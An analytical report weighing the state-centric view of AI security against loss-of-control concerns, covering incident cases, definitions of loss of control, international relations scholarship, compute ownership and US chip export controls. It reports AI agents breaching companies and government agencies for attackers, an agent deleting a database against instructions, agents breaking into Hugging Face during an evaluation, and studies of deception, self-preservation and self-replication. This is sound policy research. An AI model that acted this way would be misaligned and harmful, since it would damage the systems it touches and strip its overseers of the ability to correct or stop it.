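# Is AI a tool that states control? The evidence for and against the state-centric view

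## What does the state-centric view of AI claim, and what would show it to be correct?

The state-centric view of AI, a common position in international relations and security studies, holds that the choices of states, and of the firms answerable to them, determine how AI affects security. On this view an AI system is an instrument. It may do enormous damage, but only because someone intended harm or because governments pushed one another into acting recklessly. The dangers to worry about are therefore misuse, in which a person, group or state uses AI to cause harm intentionally, and interstate competition, in which rivalry between states over AI may lead to arms racing, haste and conflict. Other researchers worry about loss of control, which roughly means that AI systems act outside anyone's effective direction and people cannot readily correct or stop them. The two sides disagree about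 whether this danger is real enough, and distinct enough from the other two, to be treated separately.

A crime reported in 2026 shows why the view seems natural. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) says that researchers at the security group OALABS recovered over 1,000 sessions from a compromised server. In these sessions, an attacker had used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which are AI agents, meaning systems that plan and take actions over many steps, such as running code or using websites. In many cases the attacker typed only a vague request, and Claude then looked for exposed services, identified possible weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and checked that it worked. SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies* describes a similar case, in which Claude Code executed about 75% of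 the remote commands that a single hacker sent to government computers.

The state-centric view easily explains these cases. A person wanted to break in, identifiable firms supplied the models, and the police of some state can make an arrest. The agents did most of the work, but the purpose was the attacker's throughout. That last claim is the tool framing, which assumes that an AI system carries out the purposes of whoever operates it and has no purposes of its own that matter. The 75% figure does not contradict this assumption, because it measures labour and does not measure purpose.

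Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) fits too. Those it describes abusing Anthropic's models are all people or organisations: suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals out for money, commercial spyware vendors, state propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals. But a report on threat actors is designed to find people, so it could easily miss an AI agent working on nobody's behalf.

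Critics also use "state-centric" to describe a view of whom security policy should protect. *The LLM Mirage* (2026), a paper on AI and weapons controls, warns that its own vantage point in US national security "risks reproducing a state-centric view of security" and so obscuring whose safety comes first. In this report, the term refers to a view of who, or what, acts.

### Four claims

The view is a bundle, and parts of it could be true while others are false. It comes apart into four claims:

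1. States and firms control compute (the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models) and decide how models are deployed.
2. States hold the force needed to stop any AI system.
3. Harm from AI therefore comes mainly through misuse and interstate competition.
4. Analysts can leave loss of control out, or treat it as a minor case of something familiar, such as an industrial accident.

Control of compute and deployment has to mean more than ownership, because an owner may not know what is running on its machines. The claim is stronger if a small number of identifiable owners run nearly all the capable systems, know what those systems are doing on their machines and can switch them off. It is weaker if capable open-weight models are in wide use, because anyone can download the weights (the numbers that make up the model) and run them on any machine with enough compute. It is weaker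 still if agents can earn the money to keep themselves running. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites two projects, Conway and Moltbook, as early signs of this, with agents earning cryptocurrency to fund their own operation. A self-sovereign agent is one that obtains its own compute and money, so that no single owner can switch it off.

A state can cut the power to a data centre it has found on its own territory. To stop *any* AI system, though, it must also be able to find the system, reach every copy and accept the damage this causes. The claim that states can stop any AI system by force would be supported if governments shut down programs that had spread across many machines, quickly and with little damage. Copies beyond a government's reach, or on computers that hospitals and banks cannot do without, would count against it, as would repeated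 failures to establish who or what was responsible for an attack (attribution).

The state-centric view infers that misuse will cause most of the harm from AI because states control it, but this inference is weaker than it looks. An agent can do damage before anyone notices, even when a firm owns every machine involved and the government has ample police. Misuse could also cause most of the harm if agents escaped all control but proved mostly harmless. Sorting real incidents by whether anyone intended the result would test the claim about misuse.

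Competition makes accidents harder to classify. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that those who deploy AI may face pressure to spend less on safeguards, so competition can contribute to an accident. But if an analyst attributes every such accident to interstate competition, the state-centric claim becomes impossible to refute. A fairer test is whether the same harm would have occurred if the AI system had done only what its operators wanted.

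A strategist can focus mostly on states and still count loss of control as a threat. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) relies heavily on the language of deterrence and the balance of power, but also names uncontrolled AI systems as one of three threats to national security, alongside rival states and rogue actors. Leaving loss of control out is justified if existing concepts describe loss-of-control cases adequately and existing remedies work on them, but not if the remedies stop working because the AI system resists them. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) proposes something like a circuit breaker when control fails by accident, and escalating measures when an AI system is itself working to undermine control. If that is right, a government that treats every case as an accident will prepare only the circuit breaker.

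### Three readings of "correct"

People who argue about the state-centric view are often arguing about different questions. Some may be asking whether it describes what has happened so far, others whether it will hold in the coming years, and others whether governments should act on it even if it is incomplete.

The record of AI incidents tests the state-centric view as an account of what has happened so far. The record supports the view if serious harm nearly always traces back to human intent or to rivalry, and if people quickly stopped the agents that strayed. Events such as the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation, would count against it. Such events count for more if the damage was greater and the agents were harder to stop.

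Past control over AI is not a reliable guide to future control when the technology is changing this fast. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a severe loss of control would require AI systems that are able to undermine human control, are inclined to do so, and are deployed in a way that gives them the opportunity. The state-centric view can hold if any one of these conditions stays absent, for example because operators keep permissions narrow, but it becomes harder to defend if all three grow together. In February 2026 the report judged that systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, at levels too low for loss of control. It also found that the length of task agents can handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate it grows more than two and a half times in ten months, so a judgement about capability goes out of date quickly.

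There is also a limit to the evidence anyone can reasonably demand. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. They assessed whether each study measured the property it was meant to measure, covered its full scope, and had findings that would hold outside the laboratory. Their overall verdict was "weakly plausible", which grades the strength and direction of the evidence and does not estimate probability. The systems studied dated from mid-2025 or earlier. No study scored highly on whether its findings would hold outside the laboratory, and Uuk and colleagues think responsible researchers may never be able to show this for the most dangerous properties. For example, the most realistic test of whether people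 can recall a self-copying agent is to release one. The lack of such a test does not refute concerns about loss of control, but it does leave a gap in the evidence for them.

The state-centric view is easiest to defend if it only has to be useful for policy. A government could be wrong about loss of control and still take precautions that happen to cover it. For example, Uuk and colleagues point out that tests for persuasion and autonomous replication are also useful to people worried about misuse. It would count against the view if it encouraged a decision that made loss of control more likely, or if nobody took an easy precaution because no ministry thought the problem was its own. The timing of precautions also matters. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* discusses what the International AI Safety Report calls the "evidence dilemma": early measures may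 turn out to be unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting for clear evidence can mean systematically neglecting some risks.

### What makes a pathway "dominant"

The claim that harm comes "mainly" through misuse and competition is also ambiguous. The main pathway could be the most frequent one, the one that has done the most harm to date, or the one with the largest expected harm, which is the sum of each possible outcome's severity multiplied by its probability. Misuse could easily be the most frequent pathway and the most harmful to date without having the largest expected harm.

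A loss-of-control catastrophe can be very unlikely and still outweigh regular misuse in expected harm. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a playbook on loss of control from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, use economic cost as a stand-in for severity. Their scale tops out at $550 trillion, for scenarios of human extinction. They also mark a threshold of $1.4 billion for national-level events, which they took from a US government assessment and adjusted for inflation. Suppose, for illustration, that misuse causes one $1.4 billion event every year. A $550 trillion catastrophe would match that in expected harm if its yearly probability were about one in 400,000. At one in 10,000, its expected cost would be $55 billion a year, roughly forty times as much.

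The ranking supports the worried side less than it may appear to, because it depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody knows how to measure. The experts surveyed in *International AI Safety Report 2026* range from those who find such outcomes implausible to those who take extinction seriously. A sceptic can accept the arithmetic and reply that the probability was made up, but cannot cite the number of cybercrimes as evidence about expected harm.

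Even counting incidents is harder than it sounds, because the count depends on what qualifies as loss of control.

### What counts as loss of control

A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control, called the term "loss of control" "poorly defined to date". Official definitions vary widely in what they cover. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which, read literally, covers an ordinary malfunction. The definition in a US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is broader still and includes a system that behaves contrary to its instructions. The definition in *International AI Safety Report 2026* is much narrower. It requires that systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or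 impossible.

The definitions also differ over how control is lost. In active loss of control, the AI system undermines human control, for instance by evading oversight or resisting shutdown. In passive loss of control, people stop exercising control because they rely on the system or can no longer follow what it does. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes cases by speed, from a sudden breakout to years of growing dependence, and by whether anyone intended the loss of control. The choice of scope changes the argument considerably. The International AI Safety Report's section on loss of control deals with the active kind, and Uuk and colleagues narrow the scope further to systems that seek power without any human intending them to. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*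 includes the passive kind and gradual change across whole institutions.

Stix and colleagues try to bring order by degree. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios of loss of control, and could put a cost on 12. From these they drew three bands, set by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt):

- Deviation: some harm, easy to contain, below the $1.4 billion threshold. Their examples are a coding agent that deleted a production database after being told to change nothing, and OpenAI's Operator agent, which bought something when its user had asked only for the cheapest option.
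- Bounded loss of control: great damage that people can contain, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here.
- Strict loss of control: permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction. The other four fall here.

Stix and colleagues reserve the term "loss of control" for the upper two bands, and found that nothing had reached them by late 2025. The bands are helpful, but the threshold is somewhat suspect. They set it there partly because all the scenarios in the literature lie above it, and people who write scenarios tend to write about disasters. They also used the same cost estimate for persistence as for severity, so their graph cannot show an outcome that costs little but is very hard to stop, such as an agent that copies itself from server to server while doing little harm.

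*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) starts instead by defining control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control in this sense comes in degrees and is always relative to who has it and at what level. If a driver steals a delivery truck, for example, the driver is in control and the company is not. The paper also distinguishes the entity, which sets goals, from the system it uses to reach them, and argues that more autonomous AI can be both. AI need not be conscious to set goals in this sense, just as a corporation can pursue profit without being conscious.

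That weakens the tool framing but doesn't refute it, since a hired contractor also has goals and usually does the job. The definition, however, is too broad. Courts overwhelmed by AI-generated fake evidence have lost some control in this sense, and Chin and colleagues acknowledge that the potential for such losses has existed for a long time. If nearly every failure counts as a loss of control, the state-centric view is wrong by definition, which leaves nothing to investigate. Their question "who has lost control?" is still useful. For example, the 14 breached companies lost control of their networks, but the attacker was directing the agents, so the case is misuse.

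From here on, loss of control means a situation in which AI systems act outside anyone's effective direction and people cannot readily correct or stop them. Both conditions must hold, so the deleted database, which fails the second, remains a deviation. Cases can be active or passive, and sudden or gradual. The definition sets no minimum level of harm, which makes counterexamples to the state-centric view easier to find than they would be under Stix and colleagues' threshold. Any case that meets the definition therefore needs a statement of its severity. It also does not matter how the situation began. Someone who deliberately releases an agent to do damage has committed misuse, but if the agent later stops following its owner and nobody can readily shut it down, the case becomes loss of control.

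## Why do many security scholars treat AI as an instrument?

Part of the reason is that the older ideas of international relations still seem to work. Bode's *AI Technologies and International Relations*, a 2024 review, sorts the field's research on AI into four main themes: the balance of power, governance, disinformation and ethics. Scholars who study the balance of power ask, for example, what happens to stability if one state leads in AI, and whether China and the United States make each other less secure by competing over it. They mostly add AI to established theories. Bode finds that scholars in strategic studies as a whole see no pressing need for new concepts.

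Bode describes two ways in which strategists think about technology. Instrumentalists see it as a set of neutral tools that states use for their own ends, so they have limited interest in the technology itself. Determinists think that technology develops by its own logic and that states can only adapt. The field as a whole therefore doesn't regard AI as a tool. But determinists treat AI as a trend rather than an actor, so neither approach can easily account for a particular AI system that does something nobody asked for.

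Newer research is broader. Some scholars study technology as a product of society and politics. Others object that talk of an "AI arms race" hides chances to cooperate, and a third group wants the field to look beyond the great powers to technology companies and the Global South. All three depart from a narrow focus on states, though the actors they add are still people and their organisations.

*Charting AI IR*, Baele and Bukhari's introduction to a collection of articles by specialists on AI and world politics, concludes that AI appears to accentuate existing gaps and rivalries without shaking the international system. They decline to give a single verdict on how revolutionary AI is, but their conclusion is more sober than the survey they open with, in which 73% of 480 AI researchers thought that automation by AI was likely to change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution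 did. The states and firms that already dominate are most likely to benefit from military AI. Great powers with a technological edge can steer or stall negotiations over autonomous weapons, and smaller states face more pressure to side with Washington or Beijing. Baele and Bukhari expect AI to worsen cyber conflict more than to reconfigure it.

One danger they mention fits the view of AI as an instrument less well. A chain of automatic decisions by AI in nuclear command and control could set off a rapid escalation that nobody wanted. Even then, the systems would belong to states, and the disaster would be a war between states.

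*Theories of AI and the Necessity of Moving Between Disciplines* defends the field's existing theories by arguing that technologies operate within human systems and that "we already know quite a lot about how these work". This is a sensible starting assumption, but the reviews cannot test it. They record what scholars think and predate the AI agents of 2026, so the case for the instrument view has to rest on the arguments behind it.

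### Prediction and judgment

*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay 2022) makes the best-known of these arguments, which starts from the economic idea that when something becomes cheap, whatever people use alongside it becomes more valuable. Machine learning has made prediction cheap, where "prediction" means using available data to fill in missing data. A summary from Georgia Tech, where Lindsay works, divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Judgment means working out the best way to act in line with one's goals and values, and Goldfarb and Lindsay reserve it for people.

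The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War* illustrates the division with the decision to carry an umbrella. AI may predict whether it will rain, but a person must decide whether the risk of getting wet justifies the hassle.

A decision to shoot has the same structure. Suppose that a vehicle approaches a checkpoint and a machine estimates the probability *p* that it is hostile. Let *C* be the harm of firing on civilians and *H* the harm of letting an attacker through. Firing has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *C*, and holding fire has an expected harm of *p* × *H*. It makes sense to fire only if *p* is greater than *C* / (*C* + *H*). A commander who thinks that killing civilians is nine times as bad as letting an attacker through should require 90% confidence, while one who thinks the two are equally bad should require 50%. The machine estimates *p*, but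 data about vehicles cannot determine how bad it is to kill the people inside.

This simple version also shows a weakness in the argument, because better prediction can make judgment less important in a particular decision. If the machine reports 70%, the two commanders give opposite orders because their values differ. If it becomes so accurate that it always reports more than 99% or less than 1%, they agree on the order every time despite that difference.

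Goldfarb and Lindsay point out that war is rarely orderly. Firms such as Amazon and FedEx get value from AI because they have invested in data and thought carefully about what to predict. Armies may have neither good data nor clear judgment, so Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI-enabled war to bring uncertainty, organisational friction and persistent controversy. As prediction gets easier, people are also tempted to use it for many more decisions, and someone has to judge what matters in each one.

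But a person can sometimes decide this once, in advance, and leave a machine to apply the decision thousands of times. The commander who sets the threshold at 90% has exercised judgment, but may be asleep when the gun fires. So even if people supply all the judgment, they may not be able to intervene.

### Ordinary organisations and ordinary politics

*AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025) goes much further than the joint article. Lindsay puts the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) appearing in 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at "approximately zero", taking AGI to mean a single system that exceeds human cognitive abilities in all areas.

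Lindsay's argument rests on the claim that computers do not care about anything. The philosopher John Haugeland made this point in 1979 about an earlier kind of AI, and Lindsay holds that it applies equally to today's language models, which cannot make meaningful moral or institutional commitments. War, by contrast, is a contest between people who are willing to kill and die. Armed forces often describe decisions as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Sensors now observe more than ever, automated weapons act quickly, and AI fills in missing data. But judgment guides the whole cycle, and Lindsay thinks it remains as much a human function as it was in the Bronze Age, so armed forces that automate more will depend even more on people.

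Lindsay therefore argues that the real problems of military AI are those of normal organisations and politics. Governments may start wars because they expect too much of AI, then get stuck in long, bloody conflicts that it fails to win. Officers who rely on it too heavily may lose the ability to read and reason for themselves. Money that should have gone into people may go into machines, and disappointed investors could set off a financial crisis. All of this could happen without any AI system escaping control, and a defence ministry would be foolish to ignore these risks.

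Two of Lindsay's other arguments are weaker. Lindsay says that the last book Henry Kissinger co-wrote contradicts itself, and points out that anything follows from a contradiction. The book predicts that leaders will be unable to trust their best intelligence, but also that machines will kill with little uncertainty. Both can be true, since a state can have very accurate weapons and a poor idea of what its enemy intends. Lindsay also notes that AI firms and defence contractors profit from both the dream of AGI and the fear of it. That is a good reason to distrust their forecasts and the probabilities attached to them, but a much weaker reason to doubt a record of what the firms' agents have already done.

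The larger difficulty is defining AGI as AI that outperforms people at everything. An agent might need only a few skills to escape human control, such as finding passwords, copying files and avoiding notice. The same problem affects an article in Lawfare that urges patience by citing AI researchers whose average forecast does not reach a 50% chance of full labour automation until the 2100s. Even if that forecast is right, an AI agent can cause serious trouble on a network before all labour is automated. Lindsay's "approximately zero" could also be right without answering the question about loss of control.

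### Adoption before superintelligence

Another group of scholars accepts that AI is powerful but doubts that whoever builds the most intelligent system will gain the most. Baele and Bukhari cite political scientist Michael Horowitz's point that AI is spreading rapidly through civilian industry, so being first should matter less than it did with nuclear technology. In a 2025 article in *Foreign Affairs*, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argued that adoption matters more than superintelligence.

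China is the usual point of comparison. Semafor's *Chasing AGI could backfire for US, experts say* (2025) reports the argument that Washington and Silicon Valley have become entranced by superintelligence while China has concentrated on steady progress and widespread use, especially in robotics. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five AI races between the two countries. Only one is the race to innovate, while two are races to put AI to use, one in national security organisations and the other in the economy.

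This is fairly persuasive as an account of national power, because a country that invents a remarkable system gains little if it leaves it in the laboratory. The argument bears only indirectly on loss of control, but its implications there are worrying. Adoption means connecting AI systems to more databases, payment systems and weapons. A government that followed the advice and adopted AI quickly would give its AI agents more access, whether or not it had learned to supervise them.

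### The power that people grant

Two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, offer the version of the instrument view that depends least on AI being limited. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI to electricity and the internet and opposes treating it as a separate species. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

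These scholars argue that control depends on the power people grant a system, not on how intelligent it is. A mediocre program with the password to an electricity grid could do far more than a brilliant one on an isolated computer. People issue the passwords, set the spending limits and decide which actions need approval. On this view, an operator can keep control of a very capable system by restricting what it may do, without first making sure that its goals are the right ones.

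*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, suggests that the essay it responds to is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be so, but a comforting argument can still be correct, and the essay deserves an answer on its merits.

Kapoor and Narayanan updated their position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), written with Rishi Bommasani. The paper charts attitudes to AI by how seriously people take its potential to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects. Many AI company leaders take the potential seriously but give little weight to the bottlenecks. Defenders of existing professions and rules tend to do the reverse. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both seriously.

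Kapoor and colleagues expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they believe that human and organisational change will set the pace of the social effects. Clinical trials are an example of such a bottleneck. Even if AI greatly speeds up drug discovery, trials still take years because regulators need to know that a drug is safe. Kapoor and colleagues therefore think the useful question is how to make the testing faster.

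Kapoor and colleagues are much less dismissive than Lindsay. They take seriously the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research, and plan to measure progress towards it. But they see a "growing chasm" between tasks where success is easy to verify, on which AI has advanced rapidly, and open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that frontier agents had written.

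That result is evidence that agents cannot yet do the whole job of an AI researcher. It is weaker evidence that humans will keep doing AI research, because much of that research is easy to score. For example, researchers can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's error rate, and an agent that cannot write a decent paper might still find a method that does.

### What the agents of 2026 changed

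By late 2026, some of the premises behind these arguments had failed, mostly premises about what AI can do. Others had held up well.

AI systems now do more than fill in missing data, which is what Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote about. In the breach of 14 companies, a criminal supplied the reason for the attack, but Claude often planned the steps itself from a vague request. Agents can also complete much longer tasks than before, and the length has grown at the rate the International AI Safety Report described. AI systems have also produced original proofs of mathematical statements that had long been open. Proofs are a particularly good test because nobody can look up the answer to an open problem and a computer can check the reasoning.

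Kapoor and colleagues describe a chasm between tasks whose results are easy to verify and tasks whose results are not, and all these successes are in the first group. An attempt to hack a system or prove a theorem clearly succeeds or fails. Commanding an army or negotiating a ceasefire offers no such quick feedback, and AI may well lack the judgment for such work. But that claim is far narrower than Lindsay's, which is about judgment in general. The narrower claim also doesn't cover hacking, which is among the abilities that matter most for loss of control.

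Part of the problem is that "judgment" in the four-part scheme covers both choosing goals and choosing how to pursue them. The tool framing requires people to control both. People still mostly choose the goals, but agents now make many of the choices about how to pursue them, and an agent can pursue an acceptable goal by a method its operator would have forbidden.

The premise that institutions are slow to change still holds. Hospitals, courts and armies did not reorganise in 2026 even though a model could prove theorems. But this slowness protects people from only some of AI's effects. Most of the benefits require cooperation, such as patients enrolling in a trial or staff changing how they work, while harm often does not. Claude Code could run commands on the computers of the nine Mexican government agencies whether or not they had adopted AI.

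The same case complicates the premise that people grant AI its power. The hacker gave Claude Code some instructions and access to a computer. The agencies granted it nothing, but it still ended up operating inside their systems. An agent with a modest grant of power can evidently turn it into a larger one, at the expense of people who were never consulted. The claim that humans decide how much power an AI system has therefore depends on which humans are meant.

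Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably reply that the agencies' weak defences also resulted from human choices, and that better defences would have stopped both human and AI intruders. Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected part of managing AI risk, and they want more of it because they expect highly capable models to stay widely available. On this account, the premise holds as long as defenders keep pace with attackers, which they may or may not do, so it is no longer a general truth about technology.

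### Could an AI system be an actor in its own right?

The scholars discussed so far, including most of the critics, assume that the actors are people and organisations, but some theorists do not. Bode places these theorists within the ethics theme, where scholars ask most directly whether old concepts such as agency are still adequate. Bode defines agency as the ability to make choices and decisions and to act on them.

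International relations scholars are in a weak position to insist that only human beings can have agency, because their theories routinely attribute interests, aims and decisions to states, which are not conscious. Scholars have also reconsidered what counts as an instrument before. The field's leading theories long treated bodies such as the United Nations as mere instruments of their members. Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore challenged this view in 1999, and a growing number of scholars now accept that such organisations act in their own right.

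The theorists who extend this reasoning to AI consider an organisation an agent because it can gather information, weigh it through some procedure, review its own conduct, change its rules and carry out its decisions. None of this requires feelings or a body, so an AI system could in principle qualify. But they hold that to be a *moral* agent, one that can bear duties and deserve blame, a system would have to be able to examine the aims its makers gave it and revise them for reasons of its own. Phalanx, a naval defence system that can find, track and fire on targets by itself, falls far short of this condition. The theorists judged that the language models of the early 2020s also failed it, and called such systems tools.

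So the disagreement with the mainstream is narrower than it first appears. These theorists object that the field has assumed its answer without examining it, and they want it to keep checking as the technology develops. They also worry about the opposite mistake, which is to treat a tool as a decision-maker. A colonel once halted a test of a mine-clearing robot when it was dragging itself forward on its last remaining leg, and called the exercise inhumane. Soldiers who see a victim in a machine like that could just as easily see a decision-maker, and then nobody would be held responsible for what it did.

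*Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) also argues that both the panic over rogue machine minds and the utopian hype rest on broken metaphors that misdirect public concern. Sinha was writing after the Hugging Face break-in, and after President Trump had proposed to the United Nations that AI be renamed "super intelligence". The criticism is fair when a claim depends on the metaphor, as Trump's slogan does. It has less force against a plain description of events, such as a report that an agent entered a computer without permission and that its operators found out late, because that description doesn't depend on any claim about minds.

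Moral agency determines whether a system can be blamed, but a system without it can still be dangerous. Some computer worms have spread further than their authors wanted or could prevent, though worms have no reasons of their own. An AI agent that plans is harder to stop than a worm if it can change its approach when blocked. This requires only persistence and skill, not the capacity to reconsider its values. A scholar who correctly places all the blame on the operator can therefore still be wrong to think that the operator is in control.

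## Do states and firms control the computing power and the deployment of AI?

The state-centric view is well supported on hardware, because a handful of companies own most of it. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google, the largest owner, holds around 25% of all the compute sold since 2022, about three quarters of it on chips that Google designs itself. The other four mostly buy their chips from Nvidia.

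All five are American, so US companies own at least 71% of the total. The US share is similar when computing power is counted by location. Pilz and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, estimated that the United States hosted about 75% of the computing performance in their dataset and China about 15%. The figures for China are less reliable. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* (2026) groups Chinese companies together and infers their holdings from sales of Huawei's chips and of models that Nvidia and AMD designed to comply with US export rules. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips, and it covers what Chinese companies own, not what the Chinese government owns.

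The hardware is also difficult to hide because it uses so much power. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that by January 2026 the world's AI chips had the combined performance of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, the chip usually used as the standard for comparison. They need over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City consumes. A government could start looking for large data centres on its territory by checking electricity company records.

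### How a few governments can restrict access

AI chips depend on companies in several countries. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the circuits of the most advanced chips onto silicon. Very few factories can use these machines well, and the most important belong to TSMC in Taiwan. Nvidia designs its chips but pays TSMC to make them. The processors also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes mostly from South Korea. Other companies then build the processors into servers and install them in data centres.

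Most of these steps have only a few suppliers, so a government that can give orders to one of them can interrupt the whole chain. The United States also claims authority over certain goods made abroad with American technology, under its foreign direct product rule. This lets it restrict what a Taiwanese factory sells to a Chinese customer.

This is real state control, but very few states have it. The United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan can each block the supply of something important. China has its own chip factories and a large domestic market, but it cannot buy the best lithography machines. Most other governments own little of the compute and control none of the chokepoints.

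### Export controls in December 2026

The US government has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, but it has changed the rules several times. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a long-term trend towards tighter control. In 2023 the Commerce Department extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips and some model weights. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the scheme, which left exporters unsure how much of the earlier policy still applied. According to Wise (2026), the Commerce Department had to issue guidance in May 2026 confirming that the 2023 requirement remained in force.

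Meanwhile, the government loosened another control. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, officials began to review applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, instead of presuming they should be refused. Exporters must certify, among other things, that American buyers have enough supply and that the recipient has adequate security procedures.

The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Before then, a Chinese company that could not buy restricted chips could often rent them from a data centre in another country. Suppliers now need a licence for chips that they know will go into a data centre renting large amounts of compute to such companies, and data centres already doing so have 90 days to obtain one. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many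 American-owned buyers. Chip designers without US approval now find it harder to have advanced processors made abroad. The rule also formally abolished most of the Diffusion Rule, including the export category for model weights.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issues these controls, but according to its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote this one. Congress may go further. In *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) expects it to pass three measures by the end of the year. One would write the restrictions on Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips into law for at least 18 months. Another would ban sales to China of ASML's immersion lithography machines, an older type than its extreme-ultraviolet machines.

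The American government can require a licence even for chips going to a data centre in Brazil. But it took four years to deal with the renting of chips, although renting is a fairly obvious way around a ban on buying them.

### What is known about smuggling

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang also said Nvidia had complied with export controls. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he described a new Nvidia technology for detecting smuggling but conceded that no company could stop smuggling alone.

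Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. McGuire, drawing on New York Times reporting, describes how it obtained them. In November 2023, three weeks after the United States barred sales to Chinese-headquartered companies everywhere, a new Singapore entity became Megaspeed's owner. Four days later Megaspeed was a certified Nvidia cloud provider, although it had no customers and no experience running data centres. It ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a large commitment from the Chinese company Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent billions on chips. Its suppliers needed no licence because on paper it was Singaporean. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other companies that had bought Nvidia's chips kept supplying it.

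Huang said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips. Investigators have not yet established what Nvidia knew or how many chips reached China. McGuire considers the number of chips the most important question for the hearings to settle, and says that Huang could not or would not give a number.

Chip smuggling is a problem for the US government, but it is only limited evidence against the state-centric view. A smuggled chip still ends up in a data centre, which has an owner and which the Chinese government can presumably shut down. Control has moved from one state to another, as a theory of interstate competition would predict. The bigger problem for the state-centric view is that neither the manufacturer nor the regulator can say where the chips are, because a government cannot shut down machines it cannot find.

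### How long a lead in compute lasts

Controlling chips gives control over a capability only while that capability needs a lot of chips. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a fixed level of capability about sixfold a year. At that rate, if a model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, an equally capable one would take about 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years and 4.6 × 10²³ in three.

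The November export rule shows why this matters. Its licence requirement for rented compute applies above 12,000,000 points of "total processing performance", a score that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 of them. Suppose that a company rents exactly that many and runs them at 40% of their maximum speed. They would perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, and training the same model would take:

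| Years from now | Operations needed | Training time on 760 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | over 10 years |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | about 21 months |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | about 15 weeks |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | about 18 days |

As algorithms improve, a threshold that makes the project hopeless today would barely delay it in three years. The government can lower the threshold in response, but each reduction covers more ordinary customers and gives officials more licences to check.

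The sixfold figure is an estimate, and the result is sensitive to it. If the gain were threefold a year, the compute needed would take a little over three years to fall to 2.8 × 10²⁴, instead of two. The table also assumes that a company knows the best techniques of the time. The leading laboratories don't publish everything they discover, so most companies trying to catch up would probably need more compute than the table shows.

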